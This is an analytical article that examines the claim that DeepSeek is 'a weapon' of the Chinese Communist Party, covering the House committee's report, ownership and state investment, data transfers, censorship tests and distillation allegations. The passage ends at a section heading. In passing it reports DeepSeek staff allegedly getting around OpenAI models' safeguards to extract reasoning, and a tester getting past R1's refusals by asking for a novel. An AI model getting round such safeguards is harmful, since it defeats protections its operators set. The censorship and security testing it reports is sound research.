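# John Moolenaar's claim that DeepSeek is "a weapon in the Chinese Communist Party's arsenal"

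## The statement, the report and the main positions

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. It makes large language models, the software behind chatbots, and became famous in January 2025 when it released a reasoning model called R1. On 16 April 2025 the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) published a report on the company, "DeepSeek Unmasked". The committee's press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), included a written statement by its chairman, the Michigan Republican John Moolenaar. He said the report "makes it clear" that DeepSeek "isn't just another AI app". He called it "a weapon in the Chinese Communist Party's arsenal" and said it was "designed to spy on Americans, steal our technology, and subvert U.S. law".

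That sentence makes claims about conduct, purpose and control, and each needs different evidence. Network traffic, account records or shipping papers can show whether DeepSeek spied, stole or broke export law. "Designed to" is a claim about purpose, which internal documents, testimony, or design choices that make no commercial sense could support. "Arsenal" implies that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) controls DeepSeek, which depends on who owns the company, what the law compels it to do and whether anyone gives it orders. Proof of the conduct would not establish purpose or control, since a company may send data to China simply because its servers are there.

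### The committee and its report

The House set up the Select Committee in 2023 to study strategic competition with the CCP. The committee holds hearings, investigates and makes recommendations, but it cannot send bills to the floor, and its findings are not binding. Moolenaar released the report with Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat. The report and its subtitle, which calls DeepSeek the CCP's "latest tool", are therefore bipartisan, but the "weapon" sentence is Moolenaar's own.

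The report has about eleven pages of text and 43 notes. Most of the notes cite press articles and outside researchers such as security firms, a chip analysis company and a think tank. The committee also used a letter from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, along with conversations with unnamed industry leaders and a set of Chinese corporate filings. It published neither the full letter nor the filings, so outsiders cannot check them. No note cites an intelligence assessment, an internal DeepSeek document or an instruction from a Chinese official.

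The committee made four findings:

1. DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a firm that the US Defense Department lists as a Chinese military company.
2. DeepSeek covertly alters its answers to fit CCP propaganda, as Chinese law requires.
3. DeepSeek "highly likely" used unlawful distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of American ones.
4. DeepSeek's model appears to run on advanced Nvidia chips, reportedly including tens of thousands that the United States now restricts from export to China.

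The report's first recommendation was to expand and better enforce export controls and to address the risks of Chinese AI models, including by barring them from federal procurement and government devices. Its second was to prepare for "strategic surprise", meaning a sudden Chinese lead in advanced AI.

The report hedged several of these findings, but the committee stated them more firmly in its press release and newsletter. The committee judged distillation "highly likely" in the report, while its majority staff wrote in the press release that DeepSeek "was trained using material unlawfully obtained from U.S. AI models". The press release also described DeepSeek as "serving as" an intelligence asset, where the report had said it "can function as" one. The House Select Committee on the CCP's newsletter of 25 April, *The Select* (2025), went further and told readers that the report had revealed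 chips "illicitly diverted" to DeepSeek.

The Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP published their own announcement the same day, *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025). They wrote that DeepSeek "was likely trained" on such material. They left out Moolenaar's statement, an item on how many of DeepSeek's answers are censored, and an item accusing Nvidia's chief executive of exploiting loopholes. Elsewhere they were no more careful than the majority. Both announcements say DeepSeek sends user data to "the Chinese Communist Party", while the report's finding says the data goes to the People's Republic of China (PRC). Both also misspell the name of DeepSeek's founder.

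### DeepSeek, its app and its open weights

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also co-founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by algorithm. DeepSeek began in 2023 as Liang's side project, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, but he had been accumulating thousands of Nvidia chips since 2021. High-Flyer gave DeepSeek at least $420 million and the use of a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities* treats these figures as disproving the idea that DeepSeek was a scrappy start-up.

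R1 came out on 20 January 2025, and DeepSeek's app soon topped the download charts. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 18%, wiping out $589 billion of market value. They recovered about 9% the next day. Investors had seen a Chinese firm match leading American models at what looked like a tiny fraction of the cost. CyberScoop points out that the widely quoted figure of about $6 million covered only a final training run, not the research and hardware behind it.

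People use DeepSeek in two ways. Some use the hosted app or website, which sends each question to servers that DeepSeek runs. The Soufan Center (2025) notes that, according to the company's privacy policy, those servers are in China and store data including chat histories, device details, IP addresses and keystroke patterns. Others download the open weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, and run them on their own machines. The questions then stay on those machines unless the operator sends them elsewhere. An American company can also run the weights and sell a service built on them, and its customers may never learn that DeepSeek made the model.

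The report's spying allegation concerns DeepSeek's hosted app. Its allegations about copied models and restricted chips concern how DeepSeek built the model, so whether they are true doesn't depend on who runs it. Censorship can come from a filter on the hosted service or from the training of the model's weights.

### Who owns and controls DeepSeek

The report's account of DeepSeek's formal ownership is well supported. The committee wrote that a limited partnership, Ningbo Cheng'en, holds 99% of DeepSeek and that Liang controls the partnership through a majority stake. The filings behind this are unpublished, but Exovera's (2025) profile of the company printed registry data with the same top layer of ownership, in which the partnership holds 99% and Liang personally holds 1%. This evidence identifies Liang, a private founder, as the person in charge.

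To connect that founder to the state, the committee relied mainly on two articles from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute. *DeepSeek's Background Raises Multiple Concerns* (Brazil, 2025) gives the fuller account of DeepSeek's surroundings, and the committee's report is consistently harsher on the company than its source. The committee correctly noted that one of Liang's university teachers, Xiang Zhiyu, has done research with military uses, including drone swarms. But Brazil adds that most of Xiang's work is civilian, such as traffic-light recognition and pedestrian detection, and that his earliest paper with Liang, from 2011, is about tracking a target with a camera. Xiang's other publications are weak evidence about a company that his former student founded more than a decade later.

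The report also names Zhejiang Lab, a research institution that the provincial government, Zhejiang University and the technology group Alibaba set up. According to the committee, China's science ministry described the lab as the "core soul" of building "national strategic scientific and technological capabilities". Brazil, however, quotes the ministry as calling the lab the core soul of a local innovation corridor, and attributes the phrase about national capabilities to the lab's description of its own aims. Joining the two quotations makes the lab sound more central to the state than the ministry's words did. Brazil reports no contract, grant or joint project between the lab and DeepSeek. The link is that both belong to the same regional AI scene, where the lab funds research and recruits talent.

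The Hangzhou Chengxi Science and Technology Innovation Corridor is a subsidised development zone, and DeepSeek does operate in it. Hangzhou's 2021 plan for its AI industry calls for the city to cultivate private AI firms in the spirit of "Xi Jinping Thought", the official ideology named after China's leader. The report describes the corridor as guided by this ideology. The press release calls DeepSeek's owner a "CCP-linked company" that is "ideologically aligned with Xi Jinping Thought", and the Democrats kept that line word for word. A slogan in a city plan has thus become a description of a company's beliefs, for which neither the report nor Brazil's article offers evidence.

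There is better evidence of official favour. Matthew Johnson, in the Jamestown Foundation's *Predicting the Next 'DeepSeek Event'*, found that DeepSeek's Beijing arm was one of thirty main drafters of a national data security standard in 2023. The science ministry had twice certified a High-Flyer company as a "high-tech enterprise", which makes a company eligible for tax breaks and funding, though 13,191 firms in Zhejiang province held that certificate in 2023. In January 2025 Liang met Premier Li Qiang to comment on the government's annual work report, and Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek has close ties to Beijing* (2025) cited that meeting as its first evidence. Such an invitation shows that the state had noticed Liang, but not who directs DeepSeek.

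DeepSeek's ownership has since changed. In June 2026 it took outside money for the first time, in a round of about 50 billion yuan that included some 20 billion from Liang himself. The other investors had to go through a partnership that Liang manages and received no votes, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*, except for China's state-backed AI fund, which invested directly and kept its voting rights. The fund's stake was small, at one billion yuan in a company then worth about 400 billion.

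A second round in October raised 105.5 billion yuan. State investors supplied about 27% of the money, up from 2% in the first round, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the American outlet The Information. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* found in company records that the partnership for this round holds 17.3% of DeepSeek. Together, these figures put the state investors' new share at roughly 5% of the company. One of the largest of these investors is China Mobile, the state-owned telecoms company central to the report's finding on data. Tencent, which the Defense Department also lists as a Chinese military company, invested 10 billion yuan in each round.

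The claim about control therefore has more support now than in April 2025, when DeepSeek had no outside shareholders. But a five per cent stake is still far from control, and Liang designed the terms of the first funding round to retain control.

### The positions

The committee's best argument is that the Party can use DeepSeek whenever it likes, whether or not it founded the company or owns any of it. Chinese cybersecurity and intelligence laws, the committee wrote, compel companies to share data with the authorities, and the rules for generative AI require content that reflects "core socialist values". The committee argues that a company that refuses cannot survive. In CyberScoop, Derek B. Johnson compares the threat to that from Huawei and ZTE, Chinese makers of telecoms equipment that are subject to the same laws.

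This is a serious argument about control, or at least the means of control, but it gives much less support to the words "designed to". If DeepSeek censors its answers because the law requires it, as the committee states in its second finding, then legal compulsion explains the censorship without any hidden purpose. The committee did call the censorship "a calculated effort" to extend Chinese control over global information, but it gave no source for that. The app's weak encryption could equally be the result of careless engineering, and the committee wrote only that the practice "raises questions about why such an application would be designed this way".

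China's government rejects this framing. Claims Journal (2025) reported that neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese embassy immediately answered requests for comment when the report came out. Beijing had already objected to restrictions on DeepSeek as a politicisation of trade and technology, according to The Week's *US House Committee brands China's DeepSeek 'profound threat'* (2025). Its fullest reply came in October 2026, after Washington had banned DeepSeek from civilian agencies. A commerce ministry spokesperson called the ban discriminatory and described national security as a "pretext" for suppressing Chinese companies and disrupting fair competition, according to Global Times' *China slams US' ban of DeepSeek from government systems* (2026). The foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning spoke of "overstretching the concept of national security", according to Xinhua's *China slams U.S. ban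 on DeepSeek AI tools* (2026). In April, Mao had said that the Select Committee's efforts to contain China had become "near hysterical", according to CGTN's *Chinese Foreign Ministry* (2026).

The charge of discrimination has some merit. Many American apps also collect detailed personal data, and CyberScoop makes that comparison in describing DeepSeek's trackers. But the committee can reply that its concern is which government can demand the data, and an argument about American motives doesn't address that.

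DeepSeek has said little. Before the report appeared, the company insisted that it had used no illegally imported chips. It also reportedly denied sending user data back to China, but its own privacy policy contradicts this. Its nearest thing to a reply about its purpose is second-hand. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*, cites a source who heard Liang tell investors that DeepSeek wants to do "anything relevant to enhance the intelligence" of its models and has no interest in anything else. A founder raising money would say this whether or not it was true, but the remark fits a company that publishes its weights and took no outside capital for three years.

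Some analysts take positions between those of the two governments, accepting part of the factual case but interpreting it differently. One is Matthew Johnson, whose article the committee cites. Johnson lists the signs of official recognition but calls the part they played in DeepSeek's rise "debatable". Johnson also found no evidence to confirm rumours that the Chinese Academy of Sciences stood behind the company, one of which rested on little more than neighbouring street addresses. Johnson instead credits a dense network of talent, capital and institutions, in which private firms may be more capable than state ones. Another analyst, Brazil, is closer to the committee and calls foreign worries about data and censorship "well-founded", but goes no further than saying that DeepSeek is embedded in a state-supported ecosystem. Both wrote in February 2025, two months before Moolenaar's statement,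 so neither was responding to it, but they considered much the same ownership evidence and did not conclude that DeepSeek was a weapon.

### What followed in policy

The first restrictions covered government use and were adopted piecemeal. The Commerce Department, the Navy and states including New York, Tennessee and Virginia barred DeepSeek from official devices. On 19 October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered all civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek products, along with outside services that use its models, and to buy no more of them. According to *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, the department said that using DeepSeek "may result in" a transfer of sensitive data and "could produce actionable intelligence", and that the models "may contain malware". The possibility of harm is a sensible standard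 for deciding what to install on a government network, but it is a much lower standard than Moolenaar's claim requires.

The order does not cover private companies or personal use, and agencies will struggle to find DeepSeek inside other firms' products, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*. It is also narrower than the procurement ban on all AI models of Chinese origin that the committee had recommended eighteen months earlier. Moolenaar's No Adversarial AI Act would go further and keep the models of every "foreign adversary" out of federal systems. It was still a bill on the day of the order, when Moolenaar promoted it in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). If Congress has not passed it by early January 2027, when the present Congress ends, its sponsors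 will have to reintroduce it. In the same statement Moolenaar repeated his 2025 charge against DeepSeek, though he now called it "a tool for the CCP to spy, steal, and subvert export controls" rather than a "weapon".

A month later, on 20 November 2026, Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, published a joint report on a broader subject, American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) names only the two Republican chairmen as releasing it. The inquiry had begun in April 2026 and examined Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that these firms used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and inventory.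 The evidence differs in kind from that of 2025, as the report draws on company records and classified briefings. It runs to about fifty pages and has a classified annex.

In 2025 the Select Committee worried most about an app that sends data to China. It and the House Homeland Security Committee now argue that the free weights also serve Beijing, because cheap models spread through American products until they are hard to trace and expensive to replace. In their fourth finding, they call open-weight distribution "a deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence". As evidence they cite a State Council directive to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who describe the approach as combining cheap technology exports with an ecosystem that users find hard to leave. This is the closest either report comes to documenting a purpose,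 but it is the state's purpose for a whole industry. The directive alone doesn't show whether DeepSeek published its weights to serve that policy or the policy adopted what DeepSeek and others were already doing.

The chairmen also cite a case in which a DeepSeek model was used fairly literally as a weapon. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, and public reports traced the attack to a Chinese-made hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Anyone can download open weights and use them this way, so the attack is evidence of what the model can do for an attacker but not, by itself, of who directs DeepSeek. The recommendations that follow go beyond a ban on one company. They include building a competitive American open-weight model, finding out which Chinese models are already running in the United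 States, and penalizing developers who extract capabilities from American systems.

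## What the app sends to China and what it censors

The committee's first two findings concern where DeepSeek's hosted service sends users' questions and what it does to the answers. Most of the underlying tests are public, so readers can compare the researchers' results with the committee's description of them.

### From the user to the server

To open an account, a user gives DeepSeek an email address or phone number and a password. The company then collects whatever the user types or uploads, along with device details and keystroke patterns. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese-made DeepSeek AI model records extensive online user data*, published when R1 came out, gives a similar list from the privacy policy that also includes dates of birth.

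DeepSeek's privacy policy says that it stores this data in China. In the current version, dated 10 February, DeepSeek (2026) still names its Hangzhou company as the data's controller. *DeepSeek and the China data question*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that many foreign firms collect Europeans' data through a local subsidiary and then export it. DeepSeek has no subsidiary in Europe, so a Chinese company is legally responsible for the data from the moment a user types it.

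Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, decrypted the traffic between a web browser and five Chinese chatbots in March 2025. DeepSeek's main connection went to American and Canadian addresses belonging to Cloudflare, a US network company, and its usage logs went to addresses in the United States and Australia. The other four chatbots contacted servers in China directly. This is consistent with DeepSeek's policy, because an observer at the browser sees only the first stop, and Cloudflare passes requests on to its customers' own servers.

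Once the data is in China, Chinese law applies to it. The Select Committee cited four statutes for its statement that companies must share data with the authorities. The National Intelligence Law and the Data Security Law support it well. The first obliges organisations to assist intelligence work in accordance with the law, and the second obliges them to cooperate when police or state security bodies need data for an investigation or for national security. The Cybersecurity Law contains a similar duty to give these bodies technical help. The fourth, the Personal Information Protection Law, is mainly a privacy statute and adds little. None of these laws shows whether an agency has ever asked DeepSeek for an American's chats.

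DeepSeek's data collection is not unusual. Tech.co's *Is DeepSeek Safe?* concludes that OpenAI gathers similar data and that the big difference is where the data goes. It also says that DeepSeek's promise to share data when the law requires it is standard wording.

### The China Mobile code and the iPhone app

Beyond storage in China, the committee's first finding links DeepSeek to China Mobile, which is on the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies. The evidence comes from Feroot Security, a Canadian firm, which examined the code that a browser downloads when someone logs in to DeepSeek's website. Part of the code had been heavily scrambled to make it hard to read. Feroot deciphered it and found links to China Mobile's authentication and identity management systems. The code also appeared to take a detailed "fingerprint" of the user's device, a common technique for security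 and advertising.

The Associated Press asked two academic security experts, Serge Egelman of Berkeley and Joel Reardon of the University of Calgary, to check this. *Researchers link DeepSeek’s chatbot to Chinese Mobile* (Tau, 2025) reports that both confirmed the links. But neither Feroot nor the academics saw any data go to China Mobile when they tested logins in North America. They could not rule out that it happened for other users, and Reardon thought the code was probably active for some users or some ways of logging in. They tested only the website, not the phone app.

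Feroot's chief executive, Ivan Tsarynny, found it "hard to believe that something like this was accidental". It was probably deliberate, but that doesn't make it espionage. China Mobile has an enormous number of subscribers, so a Chinese website that lets people sign in with a phone number has an ordinary reason to connect to the operator's identity service. That explanation would also fit the North American tests, which found no transfers, though nobody has confirmed the explanation.

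The committee conceded in its report that "the extent of data transmission remains unconfirmed". Even this overstated the evidence, since the researchers had not observed any transmission to China Mobile. Without presenting new evidence, the committee wrote in the next paragraph that DeepSeek, by relying on China Mobile's infrastructure, "ensures" that Americans' data travels through and sits on networks the Chinese government controls, and then called the website and app "a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering".

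The evidence on the iPhone app is firmer. NowSecure (2025), an American company that tests mobile apps, ran the app on real iPhones and found that it sent some registration and device data unencrypted over the internet. Apple has a built-in protection that prevents this, but DeepSeek had switched it off for the whole app. Elsewhere in the app, DeepSeek had used an outdated encryption method, Triple DES, and written the key into the code, where anyone who took the app apart could find it. NowSecure also recovered a username and password from a cached file, and an attacker holding an unlocked phone could do the same.

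The committee said the app sends "much of its data without meaningful security measures", which goes further than what NowSecure showed. In the unencrypted requests NowSecure published, the app sent details such as the phone's language and operating system to a device-profiling service. The addresses NowSecure lists for the chat itself use encrypted connections.

Poor encryption is also weak evidence that DeepSeek built the app to spy for Beijing. It exposes users' data to anyone on the same network, and the Chinese authorities wouldn't need this flaw because they could demand the data from DeepSeek's own servers. NowSecure notes that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that broke into American internet providers in late 2024, could have used that access to read or alter the app's unprotected traffic. The flaw is therefore useful to Chinese hackers, but this doesn't show that DeepSeek put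 it there for them.

NowSecure also saw the app send data to Volcengine, a cloud platform owned by TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. According to Krebs on Security (2025), NowSecure could not tell whether DeepSeek was only renting a cloud service or sharing information with ByteDance more widely.

### What the regulators found

On 24 April 2025, eight days after the committee published its report, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission announced that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States between 15 January and 15 February (Radio Free Asia, *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas*, 2025). DeepSeek had not asked for users' consent or disclosed the transfers in its privacy policy. Volcano, the ByteDance affiliate behind Volcengine, was one of the Chinese companies and had received the text of users'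 prompts as well as technical data.

DeepSeek acknowledged the transfers to Volcano. It said it used Volcano's cloud services to fix security weaknesses and improve the user experience, and that Volcano was legally separate from ByteDance's other operations. The commission replied that sending the prompts was unnecessary, and confirmed that DeepSeek had stopped on 10 April. It recommended that DeepSeek delete what it had already sent.

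The commission estimated that the transfers might have affected about 1.5 million users. That figure may be too high. DeepSeek had roughly 50,000 daily users in Korea over the month, and 50,000 times thirty is 1.5 million, so the estimate seems to count someone who used the app every day as thirty users.

This is better evidence of mishandled data than anything in the committee's report, because a regulator with access to DeepSeek's documents established that the prompts themselves had gone to another Chinese company. Daum's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* reports that Nam Seok, who led the investigation, said ChatGPT and other services also transfer data abroad, but DeepSeek had neither told its users nor obtained their permission. The reported findings concern transfers to companies and do not include a finding that the Chinese state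 obtained the data. DeepSeek accepted some of the recommendations, revised its policy on 28 April and resumed downloads in Korea, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*.

European regulators had less success. Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek in January 2025 to stop processing Italians' data, after the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content because DeepSeek had not shown that Germans' data would be as well protected in China as in the European Union. IAPP treats the case as an example of the limits of enforcement abroad, since DeepSeek has no local office for European authorities to act against.

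China's foreign ministry said in February 2025 that the government has never required companies to collect or store data illegally. This denial doesn't address the committee's concern, which is about demands that Chinese law allows.

On the public evidence, DeepSeek stores Americans' data in China, and the Chinese state has legal means to obtain it. Neither the tests cited by the House Select Committee on the CCP nor the regulators' findings show that it has done so. The committee wrote in its press release that DeepSeek funnels user data "to the Chinese Communist Party", treating the state's power to get the data as proof that the Party has it.

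### The 85% figure

The best-known number in the committee's second finding, 85%, comes from Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing AI models. Webster's *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek* describes how Promptfoo's staff wrote questions on subjects that the Party was likely to censor, such as Taiwanese independence, the Cultural Revolution and Xi Jinping. They then used AI to generate more, until they had 1,360 prompts, about twenty on each topic. R1 gave a canned refusal to 1,156 of them, or 85%.

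R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but the canned refusals didn't include any, so Webster counted every response without reasoning as censored. Promptfoo sent its prompts through OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models, rather than through DeepSeek's app.

Many of the prompts were also more provocative than a normal question about Chinese history. One asked how to get around local media restrictions and broadcast pro-independence messages in Taipei. R1 replied with a paragraph saying that Taiwan has belonged to China "since ancient times". The refusals were not entirely consistent either. Kowatek's *The questions the Chinese government doesn’t want DeepSeek AI to answer*, a repost of an Ars Technica article, shows R1 answering in detail a prompt about China's military security that it had refused in Promptfoo's test.

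The committee stayed close to the original figure when it wrote that DeepSeek changes or withholds 85% of its answers on topics the Party considers politically sensitive. However, it attributed this to the chatbot and did not mention how Promptfoo had chosen its prompts. The press release says "More than 85% of DeepSeek's responses are manipulated", which is false. Promptfoo did not test recipes, homework or computer code, and its result does not show how often DeepSeek censors an ordinary user. Webster noted that most of the prompts R1 did answer were not specific enough to China. The test does not support the words "more than" either.

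### The filter and the weights

DeepSeek censors in two places, and the difference matters to anyone who runs the model independently. On DeepSeek's own website and app, a separate filter monitors the conversation. Fortune (2025) reported that when R1 came out, the chatbot responded to a question about Tiananmen Square by starting to write an account of the 1989 massacre, then deleted it and offered to talk about something else. The model had the information and began to provide it before the filter removed the answer.

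Ablove and colleagues wrote 80 sensitive questions with three experts on Chinese censorship, translated them into simplified and traditional Chinese, and asked the five chatbots each one five times. They found that DeepSeek's filter could block a question before the model began to answer, after a web search, or partway through the answer. Most blocks came during the answer, often after DeepSeek had sent nearly all of it to the user's computer, where the researchers could still read it in the network traffic. "Who is the leader of China?", for example, reliably triggered the filter because the answer contains Xi Jinping's name.

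DeepSeek's filter blocked 28 of the 80 questions (35%) at least once in English, and 30 in each form of Chinese. Baidu's chatbot blocked 59 of the English questions and ByteDance's Doubao blocked three, although the same regulator oversees all these companies. The study measured only this visible blocking, so a service that blocks few questions may still censor through the model itself.

That second kind of censorship is in the model's weights, so it remains when someone downloads the model and runs it elsewhere. Training it out may be difficult. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the Party's "information guidance", its policy of steering public opinion as well as suppressing unwelcome content.

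Pan and Xu's peer-reviewed paper *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* compares how nine Chinese and Western models responded to 145 questions about Chinese politics, each asked up to 100 times. The questions came from events that China had censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports and blocked Wikipedia pages. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused to answer about 36% of the time, while the Western models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, meaning that they lacked the key facts of a correct answer, compared with 6% to 10% for the Western models.

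The gap could have innocent causes, since Chinese models learn from Chinese text that the state has already censored. Pan and Xu reasoned that if the training text were the main cause, the models should censor much less in English, but the difference between languages was smaller than the difference between Chinese and Western models. If Chinese models were worse or more cautious in general, they should also have refused harmless questions, but most of the gap disappeared on the 30 less sensitive topics. Pan and Xu conclude that government rules are probably an important cause, but say their study cannot prove it.

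The US government has tested DeepSeek's models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives" as the American models did. The test used 190 open-ended questions, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) describes those questions as politically sensitive.

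That December, NIST published absolute scores from a larger set of questions, which give a better idea than a ratio of how common the problem is. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* measured the share of the Party's talking points that a model agreed with. The May 2025 version of R1 was the most censored Chinese model the center had tested. In Chinese, a rival model, Kimi, agreed with roughly 26% of the talking points, and R1 scored about the same. Kimi agreed with only 7% in English.

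NIST is part of a government that wants American AI to win, and the commerce secretary used the September results to say so. Its findings are still in line with the academics'. The censorship scores may be out of date, though, because they describe the models of 2025, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, covers only capability and cost.

### Chinese law and American users

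Chinese law requires any Chinese company that offers a chatbot at home to censor it, so DeepSeek may have been complying with the law rather than making the "calculated effort" the committee describes. The "core socialist values" rule comes from China's Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. The measures also prohibit content that incites separatism or harms the nation's image. Before launching a service that could influence public opinion, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. The regulator also audits how models handle political questions.

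But this explanation is incomplete, which the committee did not point out. The Interim Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they don't require DeepSeek to block an English question from Ohio. Chinese companies can treat the two audiences differently. Research that Ablove and colleagues cite found that the messaging app WeChat has one censorship policy for China and another for the rest of the world. DeepSeek's filter, however, worked the same way when Ablove and colleagues tried the service from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan.

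The law explains why DeepSeek built the censorship, but not fully why it left it on for foreigners. Beijing may have wanted it on. Or DeepSeek, a small company that was suddenly famous, may have run one service for everybody because that was cheaper and carried less political risk. The evidence fits the second explanation better. Censorship aimed at Americans should be at least as strong in English as in Chinese, and hard to get around. DeepSeek's filter blocked slightly less in English, and the models Pan and Xu tested also refused less often in English. Webster got past R1's refusals with tricks as basic as asking for a novel, and guessed that DeepSeek had done "the bare minimum necessary to satisfy CCP controls".

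The committee cited one sign of an influence campaign. According to the research firm Graphika, social media accounts linked to the Chinese state promoted R1 when it came out. This is evidence that the state saw propaganda value in DeepSeek's success, but it doesn't explain why the model answers as it does.

American models also have this problem. From Australia, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, tested ten models from DeepSeek and five American companies with identical political prompts about ten countries. Fortune (2026) reports that American models sometimes behaved as if the speech laws of authoritarian countries applied to users elsewhere. This does not show that those governments direct the American companies.

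The motive makes little difference to the user, though. Pan and Xu point out that people who ask about Tiananmen to test the chatbot already know the answer. The censorship hurts people who ask because they don't know. They can tell from a refusal that something is missing, but not from a smooth, incomplete answer. DeepSeek once refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby inscriptions praise Mao Zedong. A foreign company that builds a travel assistant on the model could unknowingly pass that censorship on to its customers.

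## Whether DeepSeek copied American models by distillation

Moolenaar's charge that DeepSeek was designed to "steal our technology" is based on the committee's third finding, which concerns how DeepSeek built R1. Distillation is common and often legitimate, so the dispute is about whose models DeepSeek used and whether it had permission.

### How distillation works

Suppose a developer wants a model that is better at mathematics. The developer collects 10,000 problems with known answers and sends each one to a stronger model four times, asking it to show its working. A program checks the 40,000 solutions against the known answers and discards the wrong ones, and another model may grade the rest for clarity. The developer then trains its own model on the remaining solutions, adjusting the weights so that the model becomes more likely to produce similar text. Researchers call the stronger model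 the teacher and the developer's model the student.

A developer can also use the teacher only to score answers that the student writes. Training then rewards the student for high scores, so the student learns from the teacher's judgement without copying its text.

DeepSeek has openly distilled its own R1 model. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the company's peer-reviewed paper in Nature, describes training smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples generated with R1. One of these, an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 47.0% when the researchers instead trained the same base model by trial and error. A company with a weaker model therefore has a good reason to train it on a stronger model's output.

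Distillation is different from stealing a model's weights. According to Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, someone stealing a leading model's weights has to copy a file of probably several terabytes from the owner's computers, but then has the whole model. Toner heads a security research centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023. Distillation requires only a customer's access to the teacher model, but it produces training material, and the developer still has to build its own model.

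Many uses of distillation are allowed. Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling larger ones, and academics often distil commercial models for research, which the companies mostly accept as long as nobody builds a commercial rival. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers to develop competing models with its output, so DeepSeek broke them if it trained R1 on the answers of OpenAI's models.

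### OpenAI's letter

The committee's main evidence is a passage in a letter from OpenAI. OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek employees had got around its models' safeguards to extract reasoning, and had used OpenAI models to grade answers and to filter and transform training data. It also found that some of R1's reasoning structures and phrases resembled those of its own models.

The statements about employees are stronger evidence than the resemblance, because OpenAI can see how customers use its service. The web contains a lot of text written by ChatGPT, so a model trained on web pages can pick up its phrasing without anyone at DeepSeek intending it.

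The committee added that DeepSeek personnel had used aliases, bought dozens of accounts and concealed their payments through international banking channels. It cited no document for this, but reported that unnamed industry leaders had "high confidence" in it. It also repeated OpenAI's remark that DeepSeek, not an American lab, was first to replicate OpenAI's reasoning models. That could be a sign of copying, but a capable lab could also have been first without copying.

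Neither OpenAI nor the committee published the account logs behind these statements. Outsiders therefore have to rely on OpenAI, which competes with DeepSeek and stands to gain from restrictions on it, although no one else would hold most of the records. Some support comes from Microsoft's security researchers, who saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek extract large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface in 2024, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. But Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, so it was not neutral either.

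The House Select Committee on the CCP made a stronger accusation in its report's summary of findings than in the section on distillation. In that section, headed "Potential Unauthorized Distillation", the committee said it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had distilled American models in violation of their owners' terms. In the summary, it kept "highly likely" but called the methods "unlawful" and accused DeepSeek of "stealing". Its press release then dropped the hedge. The change from "unauthorized" to "unlawful" matters as much as the lost hedge, because a company can break a supplier's terms without committing a crime.

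### Breach of contract, theft or crime
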